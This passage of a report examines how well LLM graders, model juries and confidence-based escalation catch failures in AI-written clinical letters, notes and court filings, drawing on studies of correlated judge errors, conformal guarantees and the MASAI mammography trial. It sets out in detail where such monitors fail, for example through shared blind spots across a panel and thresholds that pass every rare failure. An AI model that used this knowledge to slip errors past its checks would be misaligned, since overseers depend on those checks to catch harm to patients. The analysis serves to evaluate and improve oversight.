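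That result is less worrying for misses than it might seem, because the second readers followed the first readers' flags but not their passes. Hiding the first verdict also didn't clearly change how many cancers the English programme found. But Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which screening caught 83% of cancers with hidden verdicts and 76% with visible ones, though hiding them came with more biopsies that found no cancer. Hiding a model's verdict until the expert has recorded an opinion takes very little extra work, so it seems worth doing even though the evidence is mixed.

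### Panels of model graders

A panel of models, often called a jury, usually decides by majority vote or by averaging scores. Neither method suits a clinic that is mainly concerned about missed failures. If three independent graders each miss 40% of failures, a majority vote would still miss 35%. Letting any one grader stop a letter would reduce that to 6.4%, but it would also flag 14% of good letters.

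Real panels fall well short of independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula turns this into a number of "effective votes", the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

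k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and at that correlation no number of judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6. The nine voted unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A clinic would be making a serious mistake if it treated a unanimous panel as proof that a letter is safe.

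Using different companies' models helped little. Pairs of models from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. Kohli also estimated that shared difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and the items that divide people may not be hard for models.

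Adding judges doesn't solve the problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 judges on the same kind of task and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. They got more from replacing one or two of the most accurate judges in a small panel with weaker but less similar ones, which raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gain may be smaller on new items.

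Several other studies compare a panel with its best member:

| Study | Panel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 judges | 0.2 points better on one dataset, 2.5 to 6.5 points worse on two others |
| *SLMJury* (2026) | Best of ten three-judge juries | 0.06 points better |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 models answering legal questions | 6.2 points worse |
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 judge configurations for product data | Better than every single judge |

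The last row shows that a panel can help even with only about 2.6 effective votes. Model family made more difference there, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. For 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so the vote discarded correct answers that some models had given. Letting any single model block an answer would avoid that loss, but it would also cause a false alarm whenever one of the 15 objected to a good answer.

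A different kind of model may not make different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary model graders with a grader called Jev. A jury of three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev on 82 of 83 items that Jev got confidently wrong. Such close agreement might mean that some reference labels were wrong, but it gives no reason to expect a jury to catch Jev's mistakes.

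### A jury compared with clinicians

The best evidence for using juries of models in medicine comes from South Africa. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026), panels of two physicians scored 330 diagnoses of real hospital patients for safety and other qualities. Three models (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) scored the same diagnoses, and their scores were averaged to give the jury's score. A grader made a severe error if it scored a diagnosis the physicians considered dangerous at least three points too high on a five-point safety scale.

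The jury made severe errors on 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses. Its members' individual rates ranged from 3.2% to 7.4%, so the best single model did slightly better than the jury. Other physician panels, given the same information as the models, made severe errors on 16.7%. But they rescored only 30 diagnoses, and the 16.7% comes from one or two errors.

The published rates imply about 95 dangerous diagnoses, on which the three models made three, five and seven severe errors respectively. The errors fell on only eight diagnoses, and the counts imply that all three models were wrong on two of them. If the models' errors were independent, the expected number of such cases would be about 0.01. If the jury had used the lowest of the three safety scores instead of the average, it would have made two severe errors instead of four. Using the lowest score applies the either-flags rule to scores,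 and it would also have raised more false alarms.

Some of these shared errors came from the setup. In one case, the physicians' concern depended on the patient's age, which the models' prompt left out. In another, the physicians had overlooked a diagnosis that was there, so the models were right.

Rouillard and colleagues also calibrated the jury because its scores were lower than the physicians'. They fitted a curve that moved each model's scores towards the physicians' scale without changing their order. The calibrated jury matched or outperformed the second set of physicians on measures of agreement. In a gate, raising a strict grader's scores this way could let more failures through if the threshold stays the same. The severe-error rates above are for the uncalibrated scores. The models also had the physicians' diagnoses as a reference, which a clinic checking new letters would not have.

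### Cheaper juries and smaller panels

Small models make a jury very cheap. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) compared a jury of five large open models with a jury of five small ones on the same work, mostly science tasks. Judging one criterion cost 6.4 cents with the large jury and 0.19 cents with the small one. The two juries' majority verdicts agreed on 84% of criteria. The small jury split three to two on 31% of criteria, compared with 9% for the large jury.

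Looram and colleagues conclude that the two juries are not "decision-equivalent", although both gave most tasks the same total score. They had no human labels, so they can't say which jury was right when the two disagreed. For the clinic, the saving is too small to justify much risk. The small jury would save about $2.50 on a letter with 40 criteria. At $50,000 per missed failure, that saving disappears if the small jury misses half a percentage point more failures.

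A better way to save money is to drop graders that add nothing. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) build on Kohli's finding that a panel provides less information than its size suggests. They sort judges by what each adds to those already chosen. A copy adds nothing. A complement improves results generally, even if it is weak on its own. A specialist helps only with certain kinds of case, so the system calls it only for those. Using labelled examples, the method adds judges until none of the remaining ones would improve the results by more than a chosen amount.

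In one test, the judges had to decide whether computer programs worked. A cheap automatic check plus a few selected model calls was 99.0% accurate, compared with 96.2% for the full panel, and cost a quarter as much. When Zhu and colleagues added four copies of one judge, a jury that weighted its members by estimated reliability became less accurate because it counted the same opinion five times. Asking one model the same question repeatedly has a similar weakness, and it barely helped with omissions in clinical notes.

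The full panel was still worth using in some cases. On difficult mathematics and on one set of paired answers, combining every judge's verdict gave an error 21% to 31% lower than the smaller panel's. But that error measure counts misses and false alarms equally, so a clinic using this method should replace it with expected cost.

### Graders that fail for different reasons

Two graders that each miss many failures can catch most of them together if they miss different kinds. Suppose half of all failures are wrong doses and half are missing facts. One grader misses 10% of the wrong doses and 90% of the missing facts, or 50% of failures overall. If a second grader has the same strengths, the pair misses 41% of failures. If the second grader has the opposite strengths, it also misses 50% on its own, but the pair misses only 9%, compared with the 25% expected if their misses were independent.

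For clinic letters, the most promising combination is an exact check, a model that looks for each fact from the transcript, and an expert who has not seen either verdict. The exact check fails when there are gaps in the rules or records, and those gaps have little to do with why the other two fail. Experts miss failures when they are rushed or when failures are rare, and the model has trouble with facts that appear in the wrong part of the letter.

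If the clinic's three graders made independent errors and any of them could stop a letter, together they would miss 9.6% of failures, at an expected cost of $64 a letter. The exact check costs nothing to run, and adding it to the model and expert would save $12 a letter. In practice it will probably save less, because an expert would also notice many of the faults it catches.

The expert should not be able to dismiss the other graders' flags after a quick look, because that moves the process back towards the both-must-flag rule. Whoever clears a flag should have to check the named fault against the transcript or the patient's record.

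The clinic can measure the overlap by planting 100 failures and counting how many the model and the expert both miss. If their errors are independent, the count should be about 12. A count near 21 would mean a correlation of about 0.4, and a count near 30 would mean the model catches almost none of the failures the expert misses.

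## Passing uncertain cases to a stronger grader or an expert

Having an expert read every letter costs the clinic $15 a letter, although 99 letters in 100 are fine. Escalation reduces the cost because the model grader handles the clear cases and the expert reads only the uncertain ones.

The grader returns a verdict and a confidence, such as "pass, 0.97". If the confidence reaches a threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise the letter goes to a stronger model or an expert. A higher threshold lowers the grader's coverage (the share of letters it decides itself) and gives the expert more to read. The expert needs to see low-confidence passes as well as flagged letters, because if the expert reviews only flagged letters, a letter is stopped only when both the grader and the expert flag it.

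Nobody reads the letters that the grader passes confidently, so any failures among them go out.

### When deferring is worth its price

In 1970 C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition, gave a rule for when a machine should defer a case instead of deciding it. If every error costs the same and every deferral costs the same, the machine should defer whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of deferring divided by the cost of an error. For example, if an error costs $100 and deferring costs $15, it should defer any case with more than a 15% chance of error. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, describes the general form of this result, in which the best rule sets a threshold on each case's expected loss.

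The clinic's version has to allow for an imperfect expert. Let q be the chance that a letter the model would pass is a failure. Passing it costs q·L on average. Sending it to the expert costs $15 and leaves 30% of that loss, because the expert misses 30% of failures. Ignoring the expert's few false alarms, deferring is cheaper when

q > $15 ÷ (0.7 × L)

If a missed failure costs $500, the expert should read any letter with more than a 4.3% chance of failure. At $50,000, that threshold falls to 0.043%. About 0.42% of the letters that the invented model passes are failures, so at $500 the expert should read only letters at least ten times as risky as the average passed letter. At $50,000, the expert should read even a letter with an eighth of the average risk. Escalating by confidence can save money at that loss only if the confidence score picks out letters at least ten times safer than average.

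The rule also needs accurate probabilities, which models rarely supply. Kotte tested six open models on eight datasets. Average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while average error ranged from 3% to 80%. The models were most overconfident on the tasks where they performed worst. An organisation therefore has to set the threshold using labelled cases.

### A threshold that guarantees agreement

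In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed a way to pass uncertain cases to a stronger grader, for graders that predict which of two AI-written texts people would prefer.

The probability that GPT-4-turbo assigned to its own verdicts on pairs of summaries differed from its agreement with people by about 20 percentage points on average. To narrow this gap, Jung and colleagues simulated annotators. They showed the model up to five choices made by one real annotator, asked it to judge a new pair, repeated this for up to five annotators, and averaged the probabilities. If the five runs give the first summary 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the confidence is 0.8. The average gap fell to about 4 points. It was still only 8 points when the examples had random labels, so most of the gain probably came from varying the prompt and averaging, and little from imitating particular people.

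Next, they set the threshold on 500 pairs that people had labelled. The procedure starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and gradually lowers it. At each step, it counts how often the grader disagreed with people on the pairs above the threshold. It then uses the exact binomial distribution to calculate the highest true disagreement rate compatible with that count, and stops before this limit exceeds the target.

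For example, suppose the grader disagrees with people on 12 of the 200 labelled pairs above a threshold. The observed rate is 6%, and the upper limit at 90% confidence is about 9%, so the threshold meets a 10% target. With 15 disagreements, the upper limit would be about 10.5%, and the threshold would fail even though the observed rate would be 7.5%.

The last part is a cascade, in which each model has its own confidence threshold. Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, judges each pair first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to GPT-3.5-turbo, and then to GPT-4-turbo if GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence is also too low. If no model reaches its threshold, the system abstains.

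For the summaries, Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement with people and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data. The cascade decided 55.7% of the pairs on average and reached the target in 90.8% of runs, in line with their chosen confidence level of 90%. GPT-4-turbo never reached the target when it decided every pair. When they set its threshold by the observed disagreement rate, without the binomial margin, it reached the target in only 47.5% of runs and decided 57.7% of pairs, so the guarantee reduced coverage by only two percentage points.

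The cascade left 44.3% of the pairs for people to decide. It can also cost more than it appears to, because each simulated annotator needs another model call. On a set of chatbot answers, the cascade with five annotators cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once.

All three models are now badly out of date, so the coverage figures say little about current graders. The procedure works with any model, and several groups have extended it:

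- *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) replaces the simulated annotators with a confidence estimate learned from data, and meets its agreement target more reliably on four datasets.
- *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the guarantee from pairs to several candidates, by first narrowing them to a shortlist.
- *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has an uncertain grader search the web for evidence before it gives up. It then marks the case for human review, although the study didn't include any reviewers.

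Cascades of models mainly save money. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a cascade matched the best language-model judge on seven datasets at under half the cost. On the dataset where the cascade most outperformed that judge, it still did worse than the best single judge of any kind. The savings, like those from cheaper juries, are rarely worth much in high-stakes work.

### How the guarantee can hide every failure

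These guarantees limit the share of wrong verdicts among the cases the grader decides. When failures are rare, this barely limits the share of failures the grader misses. If 1% of letters should fail, a grader that confidently passes every letter would meet a 95% agreement target with full coverage while missing every failure.

Calibration wouldn't reveal the problem. A set of 500 random letters would contain about five failures, so the upper limit on disagreement would be about 2%, comfortably below the 5% allowed. Kotte gives a formula for the smallest share of cases that a system must hand over to reduce its error rate from μ to a target α:

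(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

A model that is wrong on 24% of cases has to hand over at least 15.6% of them to meet a 10% error target. The grader that passes every letter is wrong on only 1% of them, which is below its 5% target, so it doesn't have to hand over any.

A much stricter agreement target would limit misses. If at most 0.1% of the decided letters get a wrong verdict, at most about one failure in ten can get through. But to show this at 90% confidence, the clinic would need about 2,300 labelled letters above the threshold with no disagreements. False alarms also count as disagreements, so the invented model, which wrongly flags 5% of good letters, would have to escalate nearly all of those letters.

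### Setting the threshold on known failures

A more direct remedy is to calibrate on failures alone, so that good answers can't mask missed failures. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) does this for AI answers that their source documents don't support. The method gives each known failure a suspicion score and sets the threshold so that about 95% of them score above it. A new failure then also has about a 95% chance of scoring above the threshold, provided it comes from the same population.

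For a 5% miss rate this takes at least 19 known failures, with the threshold set at the lowest score among them. The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn, and an unlucky set can give a much worse threshold. To be 95% confident that its chosen threshold misses no more than 5% of failures, the clinic needs at least 59 known failures, according to a formula in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016). This is the same number as in the test with no misses, and finding them in random letters would cost the clinic about $88,500. With only 59, a single failure with an unusually low score can also force the clinic to escalate a large share of its good letters. A larger set lets it disregard a few such cases.

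The share of cases that can skip expert review depends on how well the score separates failures from good outputs. Sinha ran two tests, each with about 600 failures, using scores based on how closely an answer resembled its sources. The method caught 95.8% of answers swapped in from other questions and flagged no good answers. It caught 94.5% of plausible errors written by ChatGPT, but flagged every good answer too. The guarantee held almost exactly, but a clinic using that score would have to send the expert almost every answer. GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a grader and not calibrated, caught 67% of the ChatGPT errors and flagged 7% of the good answers.

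Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, applied a related method, conformal risk control, to AI summaries of medical text. Their system flags individual sentences instead of escalating whole documents. It marks summary sentences that the source doesn't seem to support, and source sentences that look important but missing from the summary. They set two targets:

- At most 15% of documents may contain an unsupported sentence without a flag.
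- On average, at most 15% of a document's omissions may go unmarked.

The system met both targets on average in all five tasks. For clinic conversations, it flagged about four summary sentences and 15 of the 52 source sentences. For long discharge records, it flagged 236 source sentences per document, about two thirds of the record. Meeting the target for unsupported sentences by rejecting whole summaries would have required rejecting 28% to 84% of the summaries.

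But both targets are averages over all documents, including those without errors. Errors were common in these summaries, so the targets were hard to meet. In a clinic where 1% of letters are failures, a system that flagged nothing would meet both. That clinic would need to average over failures only or set its targets far below 1%.

The guarantee also depends on whose labels it uses. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels for calibration. When two clinicians labelled 15 of the clinic conversations, the average share of omissions left unmarked was 6.7% according to one clinician's labels and 21.0% according to the other's.

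In a small study with three clinicians and 75 reviews, either the clinician or the system highlighted 79% of omissions with the flags, compared with 50% without them, and the reviews took no longer. However, an automated check found that the clinicians' edits removed omissions about equally well with and without the flags, so showing a reviewer an omission doesn't ensure that it gets corrected.

### What should trigger escalation

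A clinic can escalate a letter when the grader's confidence is low, two graders disagree, an error would be especially harmful, or the case is unlike those used for calibration.

The grader's confidence is useful for catching failures that make a letter look doubtful, but weak for those the grader doesn't detect at all. If the grader overlooks a missing allergy, it gives the letter the same high score as a good one. Inviting the grader to abstain doesn't solve this, because model graders rarely do.

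*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared two versions of a system that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. The upgrade helped only with cancers that screening was already finding, though some of the interval cancers may have been invisible at the time.

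Averaging several runs can make coarse confidence scores more useful. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), GPT-4o screened emails for a filter with a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. Averaging three scores per email increased the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105, and the share of bad emails caught rose from 28.5% to 73.2%. But averaging won't lower the model's confidence if it overlooks the same missing fact on every run.

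Disagreement between graders can reveal errors that neither grader's confidence reveals. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts checked 100 of 300 medical claims that an automated verifier had accepted. They checked all 11 claims on which the AI judges had disagreed and a random 89 of the others. Treating these 100 claims as a random sample would have overstated the error rate about threefold, which is possible with those proportions only if nearly all the errors were among the 11 disputed claims.

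An expert who reads only the letters that two model graders disagree on won't see the failures that both graders miss. If each model misses 40% of failures and their misses have a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's panel, both will pass about 25% of failures.

Severity is a reason to send a letter to the expert regardless of the model grader's score. Suppose a missed failure costs $100,000 in the 10% of letters that concern dangerous drugs such as methotrexate, and $500 in the rest. Under the clinic's version of Chow's rule, the expert should read any dangerous-drug letter with more than a 0.02% chance of being a failure. The average letter that the model passes is about 20 times as likely as that to be a failure, and a model grader's confidence is unlikely to be accurate enough to justify skipping the expert.

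| Who reads the letters | Average cost per letter |
|---|---|
| Model only | $42 |
| Model, plus the expert for dangerous drugs | $15 |
| Model and expert for every letter | $28 |

These figures cover missed failures and the expert's fee. They assume that the graders' errors are independent and that either grader can stop a letter. Routing by drug gives most of the benefit of full expert review at a tenth of the fee.

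The clinic has to know a letter's category before grading it. Zhu and colleagues point out that a routing rule can't use human labels, because a new case doesn't have them yet. It can use things like the type of case, the result of an automatic check, or disagreement between graders that have already run. They compared their method, which chooses judges partly by category, with a cascade based on confidence. Their method had lower error in seven of eight comparisons but used more calls in all eight.

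The category should come from the patient's record or the transcript. If it came from the letter, a letter that wrongly left out the methotrexate would go into the low-risk group.

A calibrated threshold is reliable only for cases like those in the calibration set. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, where the model's error rate was above the target. The thresholds failed to keep errors within the target 14 out of 16 times. Smaller changes may cause fewer failures. Jung and colleagues' cascade still met its target in over 90% of runs when they tested it on texts from models that were absent from the calibration set.

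The model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a letter is of a new kind, but fixed code can check for some of these. The code could escalate letters from a new specialty, letters longer than any in the calibration set, and every letter for a week or two after the scribe's vendor updates its software.

### A trial in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a form of escalation and followed patients long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to reading with AI support.

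In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The software also marked roughly the riskiest 1% as extra high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was obviously false, and they recalled 38.9% of them. The radiologists could see the score from the start, and at the end of each reading they switched on marks that highlighted suspicious areas.

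*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The table combines them with the earlier results.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
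| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group. The interval-cancer rate was 0.88 times the rate with double reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept any increase below 20%, so AI-supported reading met their criterion. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the confidence interval also includes an 18% increase.

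The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it may make the reduction in misses look larger than it was. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, based on the rates. Many of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years, so they would not have counted as misses under double reading.

The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from escalation, because the AI also showed radiologists where to look.

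### From mammograms to letters

The result supports giving expert time to the riskiest cases even when failures are rare. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found one cancer per 14 examinations with the top score and about one per 5,000 with scores from 1 to 7. If a score could rank letters that well, a clinic could safely move much of its second reading to the riskiest ones.

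However, a radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI trial, and the score decided only whether a second radiologist read it too. If a clinic lets a model release letters that no human has read, it removes a safeguard that the trial had. The closest equivalent for letters would be for one expert to read every letter and a second to read the riskiest.

Mammograms also differ from letters because a visible cancer appears in the image, while a missing allergy leaves nothing in the letter to find. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* distinguishes perceptual tasks, such as reading mammograms, from open-ended reasoning, in which a clinician must combine unstructured information. Checking a letter against a transcript involves some of that reasoning, so success with mammograms is weak evidence that a model can rank letters by risk.

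Showing experts the score might also have different effects when they review letters. The MASAI researchers wanted radiologists to know when cancer was likely, so that they would miss fewer cancers in high-risk examinations and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones. With letters, the failures the model overlooks will have low risk scores, and an expert who sees a low score may read less carefully.

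Outcomes are also harder to measure for letters. A missed cancer usually leads to a diagnosis that a registry records, but a missing allergy may never cause harm, or may cause harm that nobody traces to the letter. The clinic would have to rely on planting failures and having experts read a random sample of passed letters. Even with a cancer registry, MASAI needed about 100,000 women to rule out a 20% increase in misses.

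### When the queue exceeds the hours available

Escalation reduces misses only if someone has time to read the escalated letters. Suppose the clinic produces 1,000 letters a week, ten of which are failures, and escalates 200 letters that include eight of the failures. At 4.5 minutes a letter, these take 15 hours to read. If the expert has only ten hours, the clinic has several options:

| What the clinic does | Escalated letters read | Failures missed, out of 10 |
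|---|---|---|
| Pays for five more hours | 200 | 4.4 |
| Reads the riskiest 133, which contain seven failures, and releases the rest | 133 | 5.1 |
| Reads all 200 in three minutes each, and the expert's miss rate rises to 50% | 200 | 6.0 |
| Reads 133 at random and releases the rest | 133 | 6.3 |

The same grader and threshold can therefore miss 44% or 63% of failures, depending on staffing. Reading all the letters properly costs about $1,000 more a week than reading at random and catches almost two more failures, so it is worth paying for if a missed failure costs more than about $540.

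The clinic could also hold letters until someone has time to read them, but the backlog would grow by 67 letters a week, and a late letter can harm a patient too. Queues can become long even when there are enough expert hours on average, because work arrives unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, an average of about three letters are waiting when the expert is busy 80% of the time, and about 18 when the expert is busy 95%.

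Fewer false alarms would free some of those hours. In *ConformalGuard*, where 2% of emails were bad, a better-calibrated threshold reduced false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails without a clear change in the share of bad emails caught. Some of the gain from escalation may also come from more accurate review, because experts are likely to miss fewer failures when they see them more often. In the example, 4% of the escalated letters are failures, compared with 1% of all letters.

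An organisation can set its threshold to achieve a target miss rate or to fill the available reviewing hours, but usually not both. The MASAI software was set up to give about a tenth of examinations each score, which made the number of second readings fairly predictable but did not guarantee a particular miss rate. A threshold set on known failures limits misses but may escalate more letters than the staff can read. If it does, the organisation needs a better score or more reviewers. Raising the threshold to suit the staff, as U.S. Bank did with its alerts, leaves failures in letters that nobody reads.

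The clinic should also decide in advance what happens to letters still waiting at the end of the week. If software automatically releases them after 48 hours, a staff shortage will lead to missed failures that no one notices. It would be safer to hold letters about dangerous drugs until someone has read them, have the expert read those first, and release only low-stakes letters unread.

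## Three worked designs: a clinical note, a court filing and a financial report

A clinic, a law firm and a bank can all use the same kinds of grader, but their documents fail in different ways, and the law holds different people responsible for them. The designs below are illustrations based on evidence about individual graders. Nobody has tested them as complete systems, so an organisation that copied one would still have to measure how many failures the design missed.

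### What goes wrong in clinical notes

Fox and colleagues audited three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. Many doctors would probably have counted more. An AI model flagged 5,898 possible errors as important. Two models from different companies then rejected every one they could reasonably dispute, with a third settling disagreements, which left 618. Two clinicians later judged separate samples without knowing the models' verdicts. One confirmed 20 of 21 errors that the models had kept, and the other confirmed 12 of 12, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be genuine.

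Without invented names, sexes and dates, which access to patient records might have prevented, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%.

Many of the errors would look normal to anyone who hadn't heard the consultation. One doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note halved the dose. Another note replaced the patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. After telephone consultations, two of the three products described physical examinations that could not have taken place. Notes also recorded planned tests as done or turned a choice between two antibiotics into two prescriptions. There were 46 findings of this last kind, and 44 of them were critical.

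The audit included no notes written by doctors alone, so it can't show whether AI scribes make notes worse. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's own study, which found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and in 20% of doctors' notes on the same visits.

Ontario's purchasing agency tested AI scribes before approving them for doctors to buy. It sent every vendor the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals checked the notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), all 20 approved products made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, nine invented information, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. Accuracy counted for only 4% of a vendor's score, compared with 30% for its presence in Ontario. Accuracy had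 no minimum score, so a vendor could get zero for it and still win approval.

HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports that the responsible minister replied that these errors occurred in testing, not in use with doctors. But the agency approved the products after seeing the errors. The test may also have overstated the products' accuracy, because vendors produced the notes offline and could have run each recording several times before choosing which note to submit. Doctors who use scribes argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that the agency's reliance on vendors' unverified claims was a more significant finding than the errors.

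Physicians who checked their own notes at a Californian hospital system reported fewer serious problems. In the pilot behind *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, they found invented information in 11.5% of the 356 notes they assessed and an error that risked serious harm in 5.3%. Physicians left 14.9% of notes unchanged, according to the vendor's editing data for 960 notes. If they were as likely to leave a bad note unedited as a good one, about 60 of the pilot's 7,545 notes (0.8%) went into the record unedited with a serious error. That number may be lower, because physicians presumably edit bad notes more often. The total number of notes with a serious error may be higher, because a physician can edit a note without removing the error.

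### Who has to check a clinical note

Regulators mostly leave the checking to the clinician who signs the note, though the details have been changing. The Auditor General of Ontario reports that in April 2025, NHS England told British health organisations to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class. Fox and colleagues report that by August 2026, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review did not count as a medical device in Great Britain, because of that review. NHS England does require organisations to obtain the supplier's error rate and to keep auditing their notes.

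Australia treats a scribe as a medical device if it produces a diagnosis or recommendation that the clinician did not state. The US Food and Drug Administration's approach to generative AI in medical devices was still at the discussion-paper stage in August 2026. A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from device rules, but only if the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

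These rules depend on a review that may not work well. Physicians missed two thirds of the errors in the test with AI-drafted patient messages, and Fox and colleagues did not measure how many scribe errors a signing clinician would catch. Ontario did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had checked a note. The auditor recommended making this confirmation compulsory, and the purchasing agency agreed to study whether that was feasible. Compulsory confirmation would record who was responsible for the note, but it wouldn't show that anyone had read it.

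The cost formula usually supports the clinician's duty to review notes. Suppose that 5.3% of notes contain a serious failure, that a reading costs $15, and that the clinician misses two thirds of the failures. Reading then pays for itself once a serious failure costs more than about $850. For a simple kind of note in which only one in 1,000 has a serious failure, the break-even loss rises to $45,000. The formula might not justify reading those notes, but the clinician still has to review them.

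The rules also allow less checking than the formula justifies, because none of them requires a second reader. After the first doctor's review, about 3.5% of notes would still contain a serious failure. Paying $15 for a second reader who caught a third of those would be worthwhile if each failure cost more than about $1,300. This threshold assumes that the two doctors' misses are independent, but they may well overlook the same things. Even if the threshold were several times higher, a second reading would be worth paying for on notes about a drug such as methotrexate.

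### A design for the clinical note

| Failure | Grader | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose of a prescribed drug | Exact check against the electronic prescription | Both doses are in fixed fields |
| Wrong dose in spoken advice | Model grader with the transcript, then the doctor | There is no prescription to compare, and models are fairly good at finding altered content |
| Invented examination after a telephone call | Exact check against the appointment type | A telephone call can't include a physical examination |
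| Invented examination after a visit | The doctor | Doctors may examine a patient without describing it, so the transcript can't settle the question |
| Omitted allergy | The doctor's own entry, which code compares with the draft | Model graders miss many omissions |
| Planned test recorded as done | Exact check against the hospital's orders and results | A completed test normally leaves a record |

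A test for the maximum dose would have missed the halved paracetamol dose, so the check has to compare the dose in the note with the one the doctor intended. The rule about telephone calls needs an exception for measurements that patients take at home, but only if the note labels them as the patient's own. One scribe recorded a home temperature as an observed vital sign and also wrote it incorrectly as 13.7°C.

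Having the doctor enter allergies also protects against invented ones, such as the aspirin allergy that a scribe recorded when the patient's answer was inaudible. The form should include a "not established" option, because otherwise the doctor may have to record either an allergy or no allergy without knowing which is true.

The escalation path could run as follows:

1. The doctor enters allergies and medication changes before the draft appears.
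2. Code compares the draft with those entries, the prescription, the patient's record and the appointment type. If anything differs, the doctor can't sign until someone has corrected the note or the record.
3. A model from a different family than the scribe's lists the facts in the transcript and looks for each one in the note. The doctor sees its flags only after finishing an independent reading.
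4. A pharmacist or second doctor reads every note about a dangerous drug, and any note where the doctor and the model still disagree about a critical fact.

The doctor's entry is the weakest point. If the doctor forgets an allergy the patient mentioned and the hospital's records don't include it, only the model can catch the omission. The optimised prompt that Fox and colleagues tested missed about four in ten critical omissions.

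The clinic would also need to audit some of the signed notes. The census cost about $530 in model fees, or roughly 94 cents a note, so an automated audit of this kind is affordable. However, it sends complete transcripts to two AI companies, so the clinic would need data-protection agreements with both.

### What goes wrong in court filings

Failures in court filings are easier to count, because judges write about them in public. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate British list reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October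 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

The number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 in its first eight weeks, a pace that would bring its total to about 200. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. The latest counts may rise as more decisions come to light.

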